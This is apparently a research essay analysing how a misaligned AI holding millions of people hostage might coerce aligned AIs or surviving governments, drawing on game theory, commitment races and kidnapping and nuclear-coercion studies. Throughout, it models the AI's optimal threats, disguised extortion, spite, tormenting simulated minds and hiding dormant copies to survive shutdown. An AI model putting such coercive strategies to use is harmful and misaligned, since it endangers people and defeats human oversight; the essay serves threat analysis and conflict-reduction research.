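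One version of this idea is called updatelessness. Suppose someone who is good at predicting your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth (1,000 − 100) / 2 = $450 on average, and a policy of keeping your money was worth nothing. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so it pays even though it knows the coin landed heads.

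Suppose the AI makes only binding threats, and takes hostages only when it predicts that the target will pay. Its predictions are 95 per cent accurate. Once hostages are taken, a target that pays loses 20 and a target that refuses loses 100. Before anything happens, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.95 × 20 = 19, and a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. An updateless target, which keeps to the policy that looked best in advance, therefore refuses even in the unlucky one case in twenty where the AI has taken hostages. Refusing doesn't help those hostages, but the policy protects the people whom the AI would otherwise have captured in the other cases.

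### Why the AI might not adapt

The misaligned AI can choose its policy in the same way. It can decide to take hostages, and to harm them after any refusal, without first finding out what the target would do. If its threats are binding, the possible results are:

| AI's policy | Target pays when threatened | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| takes hostages | AI +19, target −20 | AI −6, target −100 |
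| takes no hostages | AI 0, target 0 | AI 0, target 0 |

There are two stable outcomes, as there were with the programs that read each other's code. If the target always refuses, the AI does best by taking no hostages. But if the AI takes hostages regardless, the target does best by paying.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why anyone should be confident that the other side will adapt. The target doesn't adapt its policy to the AI's because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the AI may reason the same way. If the AI believes that 30 per cent of targets would give in to a binding threat, it expects to gain 0.3 × 19 − 0.7 × 6 = 1.5 by making one. The target may believe that only one AI in ten makes threats regardless of the target's policy, in which case it should refuse. Both choices are sensible given these beliefs,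 but together they mean that the AI makes the threat, the target refuses and the hostages starve.

DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents would all reason alike and so arrive at compatible policies, as defenders of refusal might argue. Two AIs could accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, or pay attention to different evidence about each other. An AI's approach to bargaining might also depend on which opponents it met earlier, when less was at stake. And AIs may have to bargain over enormous stakes before they are especially good at it. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, and thinks aggressive demands will be less common than fair ones because they are riskier, but he objects that people treat the problem as solved.

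He also questions whether an updateless agent could convince anyone that it was updateless. Taking new information into account works well in almost every other situation, so others would have reason to expect the agent to do the same when threatened. An agent that reasons in the ordinary way could refuse just as firmly, but only if it had foreseen the danger and committed to refusing beforehand.

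Sticking to a policy can also mean ignoring useful information. Suppose the target has settled on refusal and then learns that this AI built its machine years before the target existed, so the target's policy can't have influenced the decision to build it. Paying would save the target 80. But if the target makes an exception for old machines, AIs have a reason to build them early or fake their age. Which exceptions are safe depends on which AIs the target is likely to meet, and it has to decide this while it still knows little about them. It can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because an AI that can predict the choice can exploit it. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, since the target's opponents get smarter too.

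Yudkowsky has proposed a milder policy than flat refusal, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. Each side first offers the deal it considers fair. If the other rejects it, the side makes a series of further offers, each somewhat worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. If the fair deal is worth 100 to each, the next offer might be worth 98 to the side making it and 99 to the other. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, they reach a deal that is worse than a fair one but better than a fight, and neither gains by asking for more.

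DiGiovanni objects that one side may prefer not to take part. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, would otherwise back down. Clippy worries that if it takes part, Friendly will feel safe from a damaging conflict and demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would struggle to check this, because it would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

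### Refusing threats but not trades

A target that wants to refuse threats and accept trades has to tell them apart, and the AI has to predict which demands the target will count as threats. An AI can make extortion look like a sale by changing its building plans, as in the earlier case of factories on inhabited farmland. If the target is fooled and pays, the AI still gains 19, minus the resources it used for the disguise. Redrawing a map of future factories takes few resources, so the target's policy only deters extortion that would be much harder to disguise than this.

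The two sides may also honestly disagree about whether a demand is a threat or a trade. An AI that has governed a region for ten years might think it has the right to move the people there, and that a payment for leaving them in place is a fair trade. The target might still judge the demand against how things stood the day before the conquest. If the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the target will see the demand as a trade and pay, that is enough to make even a binding threat worthwhile. Rejecting only unfair demands doesn't solve this problem, because whether a demand is fair depends on what each side would have had without a deal.

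A crude rule, such as never giving anything in exchange for human lives, would be much easier for the AI to predict. But the target would then have to turn down the honest sales that Greenblatt hopes might save people from an AI's industrial expansion. This trade-off between being predictable and being able to buy people's survival is an inference from the model.

### What kidnappings show

The United States has refused since 1973 to make concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation review, traces the policy to a siege in Khartoum, where Palestinian gunmen had seized two American diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen killed the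 two Americans and a Belgian official.

The best evidence that paying leads to more kidnappings comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and fitted a statistical model in which the rate of kidnapping could jump at particular dates. Depending on the group, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

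None of these groups of countries always refused. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans in 2001–2013, and in 23.8 per cent of those involving citizens of ten countries with a reputation for paying. Somebody other than the American government may have made the concessions in the American cases, but the kidnappers were still rewarded, so comparing the groups doesn't test a policy of never paying.

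New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. The think tank collected the cases of 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found that ransom policy was linked to what happened to hostages after their capture. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. PBS reports that Americans made up just under a fifth of the cases but 41 of the 90 hostages killed by their captors.

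Jenkins also finds little sign that the American policy deters kidnappers. The American and British governments have the clearest policies against paying, but a database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 and 149 of Britons, compared with 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. He thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations does far more to reduce kidnapping than refusing to pay, but he accepts that paying can encourage it. In Argentina in the 1970s, companies paid to free their executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

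These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. New America compared the number of hostages from different countries, whereas Brandt and colleagues looked at how kidnappings rose and fell after terrorists won concessions. Americans could be the most frequent victims because so many of them are in dangerous places, and still be safer than they would be if their government paid. It is also hard to infer that concessions cause kidnappings, because a terrorist group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and kidnap more people. Jenkins suggests that geography also matters, since al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to seize than Americans or Britons.

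The death rates are at least as hard to interpret. Suppose that without a policy of refusal 100 people would be kidnapped, 80 by gangs that want money and kill 5 per cent of their captives, and 20 by groups that want publicity and kill half of theirs. Fourteen hostages, or 14 per cent, would die. Now suppose refusal deters 60 of the kidnappings for money and changes nothing else. Eleven of the remaining 40 hostages would die, which is more than 27 per cent. The policy would have saved three lives, but anyone who looked only at people who were kidnapped would conclude that it had made captivity about twice as deadly.

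The policy probably still explains some of the difference in death rates, since a captor who expects no ransom has less reason to keep a hostage alive. But jihadists were also at war with the United States and had other reasons to kill Americans. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations because governments and families often keep their payments secret.

### From kidnappers to AIs

Jenkins writes that a policy of refusal might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. A powerful AI would probably know about it. If the AI could read the target's code or closely study its past decisions, it might also predict refusal accurately enough for the policy to work. And it would have little use for the publicity that terrorists get by taking hostages even when nobody pays. In these respects, refusal should work better against an AI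 than against human kidnappers. But an AI that predicts well would also recognize when a target that vows to refuse would give in under pressure. The United States, for example, secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon, after years of saying that it made no concessions.

An AI may also have a use for hostages that doesn't depend on payment. Terrorists sometimes hold captives as shields against bombing, and an AI could do the same by keeping its data centres in the same cities as its hostages. To remove this incentive, the AI's opponent would have to be willing to attack anyway, which is a much harsher policy than refusing to hand over hardware.

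One target's refusal to pay does not protect the hostages if someone else will pay for them. When Argentina's government took a hard line, the guerrillas made their demands to companies instead. A misaligned AI that expected an aligned AI to refuse could likewise turn to a government or a chip manufacturer.

The biggest difference is the number of cases. A government can justify letting a captive die by pointing to the people whom kidnappers won't seize later. In the original example, refusing loses the target 10 more than paying would, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than half of one later payment of 20. If the AI is certain to carry out the threat, refusing loses 80 more and must prevent more than four later payments. But an AI that holds fifty million people, or everyone alive, may be the last one that ever threatens the target. A target that refuses only to protect its reputation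 would then have no reason to refuse, and the AI could work this out before taking anyone hostage. To deter it, the target would need either a binding commitment made before the capture or a settled habit of choosing policies rather than individual acts. Kidnappings offer little evidence about whether an agent would stick to either when refusing might kill fifty million people.

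## Why might a threat be carried out when both sides lose by it?

If the target refuses and the AI starves its hostages, the AI loses 5 in the original example and the target loses 100. Both would have done better if the AI had let everyone go for nothing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) raises the same puzzle about states. War destroys lives and property on both sides. Governments know this before they start, so they should be able to agree on something like the result they expect from the war without fighting.

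In his simplest example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs them $20 each and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, and both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if the first side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between

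p − c₁ and p + c₂

This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so the more destructive a fight would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to fighting.

Applying the argument to hostages takes a simple inference. Any payment between 0 and 100 would leave both sides better off than starvation would. Fearon assumes, however, that the two sides can divide whatever they are bargaining over. Hardware is easy to divide, but the misaligned AI might demand that an aligned AI switch itself off, which cannot be divided. Even then, they could agree on a lottery that the aligned AI had a good chance of winning. Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars between families.

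Fearon concludes that rational opponents fight mainly because they hide what they know or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Distrust can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose the AI grows stronger every month and sincerely offers to leave the target alone. Nothing will hold it to this promise once it is strong enough to break it, so the target might attack now and accept that the hostages will die.

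### When the AI can't tell how much the target cares

Hostages can die because the AI doesn't know the most the target would give up for them. Suppose the AI sets the ransom, and the target's limit is equally likely to be 100 units of hardware or 40. The AI has bound itself to harm the hostages if the target refuses, even though harming them would lose it the equivalent of 5 units.

If the AI asks for just under 40, either kind of target pays, and it gets about 40. If it asks for just under 100, only the more caring kind pays, and it gets about

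0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 5 = 47.5

on average. So it asks for nearly 100 and carries out the threat half the time. Neither side has miscalculated. Powell (2006) describes states as facing a similar trade-off between risk and return, because a state that offers more is less likely to end up at war but keeps less for itself.

The AI takes this gamble whenever it thinks the chance of facing the more caring kind is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Its choice also depends on what it would lose by carrying out the threat. If retaliation raised this loss from 5 to 25, as in the earlier example of a counter-threat, asking for 100 would return only 37.5 on average, so the AI would ask for 40 and the hostages would live. A counter-threat too weak to stop the AI from making threats might still persuade it to ask for less.

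Couldn't the AI just lower its price after a refusal, when it has learned that the target is the less caring kind? The trouble is that if targets expected this, the more caring kind would refuse too, and wait for the discount. Suppose that after a refusal the AI harms the hostages with probability z and otherwise settles for 40. A target that would give up 100 then expects to lose 100z + 40(1 − z) = 40 + 60z by refusing, so this is the most the AI can ask for at first. On average it gets

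0.5(40 + 60z) + 0.5(40(1 − z) − 5z) = 40 + 7.5z

The hostage-taker does best by setting z to 1, which means never lowering its demand. It kills the hostages it holds against the less caring target so that the more caring one will meet the demand in full.

The less caring target wants to say that its limit is 40, but the more caring one would say the same if it helped. Fearon shows that, in his model, such announcements change nothing if the speaker loses nothing by making them. In July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but such warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

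A signal is informative only if someone with a different secret would be reluctant to send it. States can mobilize troops to show they are willing to fight, although this also makes war more likely. A target that wants to show how little it cares about the hostages has worse options. It could let the AI kill some of them, which a target that cared more would find much harder. If both sides have the technology, the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would be a much better way to prove this.

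The two sides may also disagree about what would happen in a fight. Suppose the target has a secret plan that gives it an 80 per cent chance of rescuing the hostages, so it expects to lose only 20 by refusing. The AI thinks a rescue has a 10 per cent chance of success, assumes the target expects to lose 90, and asks for 60. The target refuses, with a one in five chance of losing everyone. Describing the plan would bring the two estimates closer together but ruin the plan. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and so refused to compromise. Japan knew more than Russia about the quality of its own army, but Russia had no reason to believe its boasts.

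### Commitment races

Besides hidden information about how much the target cares, another problem is that each side may have made a commitment that the other hasn't seen. In the earlier example with a ransom of 20, we can ignore the 1 that the AI spends on upkeep and assume that the two sides would haggle and settle on 10 if neither had committed itself.

| | Target stays flexible | Target commits to refuse |
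|---|---|---|
| AI stays flexible | AI +10, target −10 | AI 0, target 0 |
| AI commits to harm after refusal | AI +20, target −20 | AI −5, target −100 |

This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that powerful AIs could end up racing to make binding commitments before their rivals do. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Whoever commits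 first can therefore coerce the other. He says he holds these strong claims only weakly.

Suppose that, with the payoffs in the table, each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed. The AI expects to gain 17.5 by committing (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5) and 9 by staying flexible. The target expects to lose 10 by committing and 11 by staying flexible (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10). So both commit, and the hostages starve. The AI would still commit if it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the target had done so. The target has much more to lose, so it should stop committing once it thinks the chance that the AI has committed is above one in nine.

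Extra information can hurt the target here, even though the target could ignore it, because the AI knows that it won't. If the target learns that the AI has bound itself to harm the hostages unless it is paid, the target's best response is to pay 20. If the target could not learn this until it had committed itself, and the AI knew that, the AI's commitment could not influence the target. The same is true in reverse, so each side wants to commit before learning what the other has done, and wants the other to learn of its commitment before committing.

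The race to commit first may lead an AI to bind itself before it thinks hard about what its rival will do, because AIs that can predict each other don't need to exchange messages. Kokotajlo stresses that the order isn't chronological, so an AI that commits next year without having thought about its rival can be ahead of one that commits today after studying its rival closely. An AI that commits before thinking is likely to commit to something foolish.

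Even a commitment to be fair can cause a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to resisting and heavily punishing bullying, but they define bullying by different formulas. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of hardware, and the second AI can use all of it but the first can use only 60. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the second AI 62.5 and the first 37.5. If each insists on the share its own formula gives it, their demands add up to 112.5, and each is committed to punishing the other as a bully.

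Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might make such a stupid commitment. It would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early, so it could well commit before it was wise enough to see the danger. Even if people rarely ruin themselves in this way, he argues, AIs might, because an AI can commit itself simply by changing its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than humans. He adds that if an aligned AI got into such fights with agents that have other values, people might wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead, since its enemies would have had no reason to threaten anything people care about.

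### Could the AIs avoid a clash?

Each side could commit itself but back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains why this might not work, using the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource but have to wait before they can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to reconsider if the demands clash. But each may reason that a rival who knows this will demand more, and so make its commitment unconditional. In the hostage example, the AI has a reason to make a serious threat if the target is known to drop its vow of refusal in response to one.

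A forum proposal, the boomerang protocol, is meant to solve this with a compulsory delay. Everyone makes commitments through a shared system, and no commitment becomes binding until a fixed time after it is published. Suppose the AI publishes its threat at noon, and the target, which hasn't seen it, publishes a vow to refuse one minute later. Before its deadline, each side submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the target, whose deadline is later, may make its decision depend on the AI's, so it can withdraw its vow if the AI keeps its threat.

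The hostages live, but the target gives in to the AI's demand. If the target had published its vow two minutes earlier, the AI would have been the one that could safely back down. The protocol may prevent the threat from being carried out, but it still rewards whoever commits first. A target could benefit from this by publishing a vow to refuse long before anyone takes hostages.

The larger difficulty is getting a misaligned AI to take part. The protocol works only if convincing commitments are hard to make elsewhere, and an AI that has built a machine to control the food depots has already made one. An AI could also cheat by having a trusted go-between submit its decision, so that the target would know before the deadline that the threat would stand.

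A target could instead make its commitments in stages. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a post by DiGiovanni, describes AIs that make partial commitments early, such as delegating later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory, and settle the details once they know more. In the meantime, an AI might deliberately cut itself off from information about the other side's commitments to show that it can't be influenced. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other side might do the same. A misaligned AI and its target could then bind themselves to incompatible policies and find out only when they started receiving that information again.

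The most confident answer is in a 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that AIs are under no real time pressure, because an AI can think for as long as it likes if it avoids simulating its rival before committing. Each AI would then commit without having seen the other's choice. Neither would gain by threatening the other, because the other would already have committed to resist by the time the threat arrived.

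Their blind commitments might still overlap a little, so the author suggested making the punishment grow with the overlap. If each side claims 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. If both sides claim d per cent and follow the same rule, each is left with 200 − 3d per cent, which is 20 per cent when both claim 60 and nothing when both claim two thirds or more. The rule therefore limits the damage much better when the overlap is small.

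Within days the author had found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose a target that has vowed to resist every threat makes an exception for opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged these opponents, and yielding to them saves the target from losing 100. But if many targets reason this way, an AI that commits itself without checking how targets will respond will get what it demands, and the race to commit starts again. Making an exception for AIs that built their machines long ago creates much the same problem. The author had already lowered their confidence in the solution to 75 per cent. In a comment on DiGiovanni's post, the author said that gradual punishment was the only part of the old post still worth keeping.

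Gradual punishment would harm fewer hostages. Suppose the AI demanded 20 and the target had bound itself to give no more than 15. If the AI punished in proportion to the shortfall, it would harm a quarter of its fifty million hostages, or twelve and a half million people, instead of all of them.

### Harm during open conflict

In the cases so far, the AI harms people only after a target refuses a demand. Once the two sides are at war, the AI may have reasons to harm people that don't depend on any particular demand. The literature on the hostage scenario doesn't cover how such a war would go, so what follows is inferred from general arguments about conflict.

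The AI might hurt hostages to show that it means to keep fighting. By Fearon's test, this is a fairly poor signal, because an AI that is indifferent to people loses little by killing them, even if it is about to surrender. The deaths show resolve only to the extent that the AI has given up something it wanted, such as the hostages' value for later bargaining.

Carrying out a threat makes more sense as punishment, when the aim is to discourage the next attack. An AI might announce that it will kill 100,000 captives for every data centre the target destroys, and then do so after an attack. But it has to decide who was responsible each time. If faulty wiring burns down a data centre and the AI blames the target, it kills 100,000 people for an attack that never happened, and the target may then retaliate.

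Carrying out a threat can also help the AI by diverting the target's resources to the victims. Suppose the AI can contaminate a city's water using 1 unit of resources, and the target would use 10 units to bring in clean water and doctors. The AI gains a military advantage even if nobody ever pays a ransom, so a reputation for refusing demands doesn't protect the inhabitants. They are worth attacking because the target is willing to help them. Injuring them serves this purpose better than killing them, because the injured need medical care.

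Automatic commitments also become more dangerous. A machine that opens the food depots only when it receives proof of payment will keep them shut whether the target has refused to pay or a cable has broken. If bombing cuts the line, people may starve even though the target has already paid their ransom, and the AI may no longer be able to stop the machine.

War also weakens deterrence, because an AI that expects the target to destroy it anyway has little left to lose by harming people. But harming them would gain it little, unless it committed to doing so in advance or wants them to suffer.

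### AIs that want to do harm

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, argue that AIs capable of a damaging conflict would fail to avoid it only in certain conditions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The AIs might be able to fight but unable to do what avoiding conflict requires, such as proving what they know or coordinating their commitments. Or the AIs might not lose much from the conflict by their own standards, so that there is no outcome they all prefer to it. They note that a conflict that is very damaging by human standards will probably be damaging by the AIs' standards too, but doesn't have to be. In the hostage example, the misaligned AI loses very little from conflict.

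Spite could remove even that small loss. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants, as an end in itself, to stop others from getting what they want. This differs from punishing others to change their behaviour. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) illustrates the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchin monkeys were equally likely to do it whenever the partner had more, however it had got the food.

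Suppose the AI gets a quarter of a unit of satisfaction from every unit the target loses. If it harms hostages that the target values at 100, it gains 25 in satisfaction and loses 5 in resources, so it is 20 better off. It no longer needs a machine or a reputation to make its threat believable. But it also enjoys taking the ransom, because paying hurts the target. A payment of x is worth 1.25x to the AI, so it prefers any payment above 16 to harming the hostages, and the target prefers any payment below 100. Spite toward the target therefore raises the lowest ransom the AI will accept, but a bargain is still possible. If the AI wanted to hurt the hostages themselves, there might be no possible bargain.

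Spite does more damage when the AI doesn't know how much the target cares. In the example with two kinds of target, demanding 100 instead of 40 gained the AI an extra 7.5 on average. With this much spite, it gains an extra 15, because the AI enjoys the target's loss whether the target gives in or refuses. The AI will risk the higher demand if it thinks the target is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be the more caring kind, compared with 43 per cent without spite.

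An AI could become spiteful without anyone intending it. Macé and colleagues suggest that training might reward spite because opponents give in to an AI they expect to fight whatever the losses. Training that selects the AI with the highest score relative to the others also rewards an AI for lowering the others' scores. An AI might also copy vengeful behaviour from people. Or it might deliberately change its own goals to strengthen its threats, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*.

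Developers could try some fairly simple remedies, such as selecting AIs on their absolute scores or filtering vengeful examples out of training data. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an AI tends to preserve them, so removing spite might help even if the AI turned out misaligned in other ways. They aren't confident that developers could shape a misaligned AI's goals like this. The remedies could also make aligned AIs easier to exploit, since rivals may offer a worse deal to an AI that seems less inclined to retaliate, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

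### How much suffering, and for how long?

In the bargaining model, a larger threat could make up for weak credibility. It can also make up for not knowing how much the target cares about the hostages, which gives the AI a reason to threaten far more harm than it expects to do. Suppose the AI wants 90 units of hardware from a target that is equally likely to be willing to give up 100 or 40 to save the hostages, and that carrying out the threat would lose the AI 5. With the original threat, the target gives in only if it is willing to give up 100, so the AI expects 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 5 = 42.5. If the AI makes the threatened harm two and a half times as bad, and the target minds in proportion, even a target that would have given up only 40 would now give up as much as 100. The target then gives in either way, and the AI gets 90.

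A larger threat can reduce the average harm to hostages if it makes targets refuse less often. If a threat ten times as bad lowers the rate of refusal from one in two to one in fifty, the average harm falls from 0.5 times the original amount to 0.2 times. But the rate can't keep falling, because some targets will have committed themselves to refusing and some messages won't arrive. If the AI makes the threat a hundred times as bad and one in fifty still ends in harm, the average rises to twice the original amount. The AI has little reason to stop at ten times, since it doesn't care about the hostages and the larger threat leaves it worse off only when the threat fails.

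Training might not correct this tendency. Macé and colleagues give the example of AIs that learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, so training can't make it milder. An AI might learn to make monstrous threats in the same way if its opponents in training always gave in. It would find out how much it loses by carrying out a threat only when a real target refused.

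What the AI can do to its hostages also depends on its resources. It can kill each person only once, and it has to feed anyone it wants to keep alive. With simulated minds, the limits are hardware and energy, and an AI with enough of both could run them faster than real time. If a rescue took one month to arrive, hostages running at a thousand times normal speed would live through about 83 years before it came. Making them suffer more intensely might take no extra hardware.

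How long the suffering lasts depends on why the AI started it. If it still hopes for a ransom, it may continue for as long as it thinks the target might pay. If it only wants to distract rescuers, it has no reason to continue after the war. A spiteful AI might never want to stop. Human ideas of punishment don't always have a limit either. *David Althaus's Shortform* describes his pilot survey, in which 22 per cent of religious participants agreed at least tentatively that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence about how many people believe this, and weaker still about AIs, but it suggests that an AI that learned about justice from human writing would find some support there for endless punishment.

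An automatic commitment lasts as long as it was programmed to. A threat to torment hostages until somebody pays puts more pressure on the target than a threat to torment them for a year after a refusal, but the torment may never end. If the target has bound itself never to pay, the machine carrying out the threat will run until it breaks or somebody destroys it. By then, the AI that built it may be gone, leaving nobody to receive the ransom.

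## Could an AI coerce surviving governments by threatening a captive population?

Suppose the misaligned AI has seized its region of fifty million people, but no aligned AI exists. Its targets would then be the governments outside the region, which still have armies, power stations, chip factories and most of the world's data centres. An AI with a weapon of mass killing could be in a similar position without holding any territory, because it could threaten people it had never captured.

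In an early example from a 2018 paper, Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that blackmails humanity with a doomsday weapon. They took the idea of such a weapon from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Their AI is "young", meaning more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent. It would be in a hurry because its owners might send a copy of it to hunt it down, and a rival could soon catch up. They guess that about a hundred teams will be within two years of one another, so the next AI would typically arrive about seven days after the last. With so little time, the AI would probably choose simple and brutal methods. They also suggest that a benevolent AI might blackmail humanity if it valued victory enough.

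They also expect people to fight an escaped AI by shutting down the Internet, turning off electricity worldwide or launching nuclear strikes. A fairly safe inference from their account is that an AI with captives would first use them to prevent such attacks.

### What the AI might demand

Governments could give the AI much of what it needs without taking any new action. It might demand that they leave the region alone, keep supplying electricity through the existing lines, stop hunting for its copies abroad, and accept its rule over the territory it holds. Or it might demand new action, such as delivering chips, building new power lines or closing rival AI projects.

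Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to prevent an action, from compellence, which uses them to bring one about. Many scholars think compellence is harder, and Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, lists some of their reasons. The threatener has to make the first move, which makes the threat less believable. Giving in may invite more demands and humiliate the target, and people tend to resist losing something they already have. These problems would make it hard for the AI to force a government to hand over chips. By contrast, a government deterred from attacking can tell its citizens that it is being careful.

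The AI can make its demands easier to meet by seizing territory before it negotiates. Sechser leaves out of his data cases where a state seizes territory and then demands that the previous owner give up its claim, because the owner can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, an AI that had already taken its region would only need the surviving governments to leave it alone.

Coercion is more complicated when the AI has several targets. Suppose five governments could attack, and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent. Suppose the AI also wants chips, which any of the five could supply, and each has a 30 per cent chance of giving in. The chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. The AI might therefore find it easier to get chips than to prevent every attack. Real governments, however, would watch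 each other and try to coordinate, so their decisions would not be independent.

Time may be the most dangerous concession. Suppose governments lose 2 on the bargaining model's scale for each month of delay they grant, and expect to lose 30 if they refuse. If they look only one month ahead, they will grant every delay, and after sixteen months they will have lost 32, more than they expected to lose by refusing at the start.

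### Cities as hostages

Nuclear deterrence also depends on holding populations hostage. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from using the power to hurt to bargain for it. A country with nuclear missiles can kill people in an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. But it has a reason to spare those cities, at least at first, because the enemy will have less reason to hold back once its cities are gone. During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other's cities, and in 1972 they agreed to limit the missile defences that might have protected those cities.

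This arrangement was mutual, but an AI has no population of its own to protect. Governments can threaten its hardware, though copies may survive elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an escaped AI could leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when the authorities relax. The AI would still have reason to avoid losing its data centres, but a government couldn't threaten it with certain destruction the way the superpowers threatened each other.

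Even for states, the power to destroy cities seems to help little in extracting concessions. Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another and threatened military force if it refused. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same cases to study nuclear weapons, but counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the threatener having to use force.

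| Threats made by | Succeeded | Study |
|---|---|---|
| all states | 41.4% | Sechser |
| states that outspent the target on their military | 36.2% | Sechser |
| states that spent less than the target | 59.6% | Sechser |
| states that also made a show of force | 50.0% | Sechser |
| states that made no show of force | 12.5% | Sechser |
| states with nuclear weapons | 20% | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
| states without nuclear weapons | 32% | Sechser and Fuhrmann |

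Once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other differences between the cases, they could no longer statistically distinguish the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Nuclear weapons therefore didn't seem to help, but the figures don't show that they were a handicap. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are somewhat more optimistic that such threats work. They find that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 per cent of the time, and expect a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage to help in some crises.

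Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that a nuclear attack might destroy what the attacker wants and turn other countries against it. A disputed territory or policy is usually not worth these risks, but a state might accept them to survive. An AI could kill captives without damaging the chips it wanted, so the first risk would matter less to it, but it would still have good reason to fear turning every government against it. If governments were about to destroy it anyway, its threat would be more like a nuclear state's threat in self-defence. Threatening captives should therefore work better for preventing attacks than for obtaining hardware.

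These comparisons are only suggestive. The data contain no threats from non-state groups or between states already at war. They also contain no deterrent threats, so they can't be used to measure how much easier deterrence is. States also choose when to make threats, so weaker states may have succeeded more often because they made threats only when they had a good chance. The figures for shows of force have a similar problem, since a state that cares enough to mobilize its army may be more convincing for other reasons.

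Governments might fail to free the captives by threatening the AI. North Korea in 1968, Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979 all held American captives and were far weaker than the United States, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the American threats against them as failures. Nuclear weapons can't rescue hostages, and using them on the region where the captives are held would kill the people the governments wanted to save.

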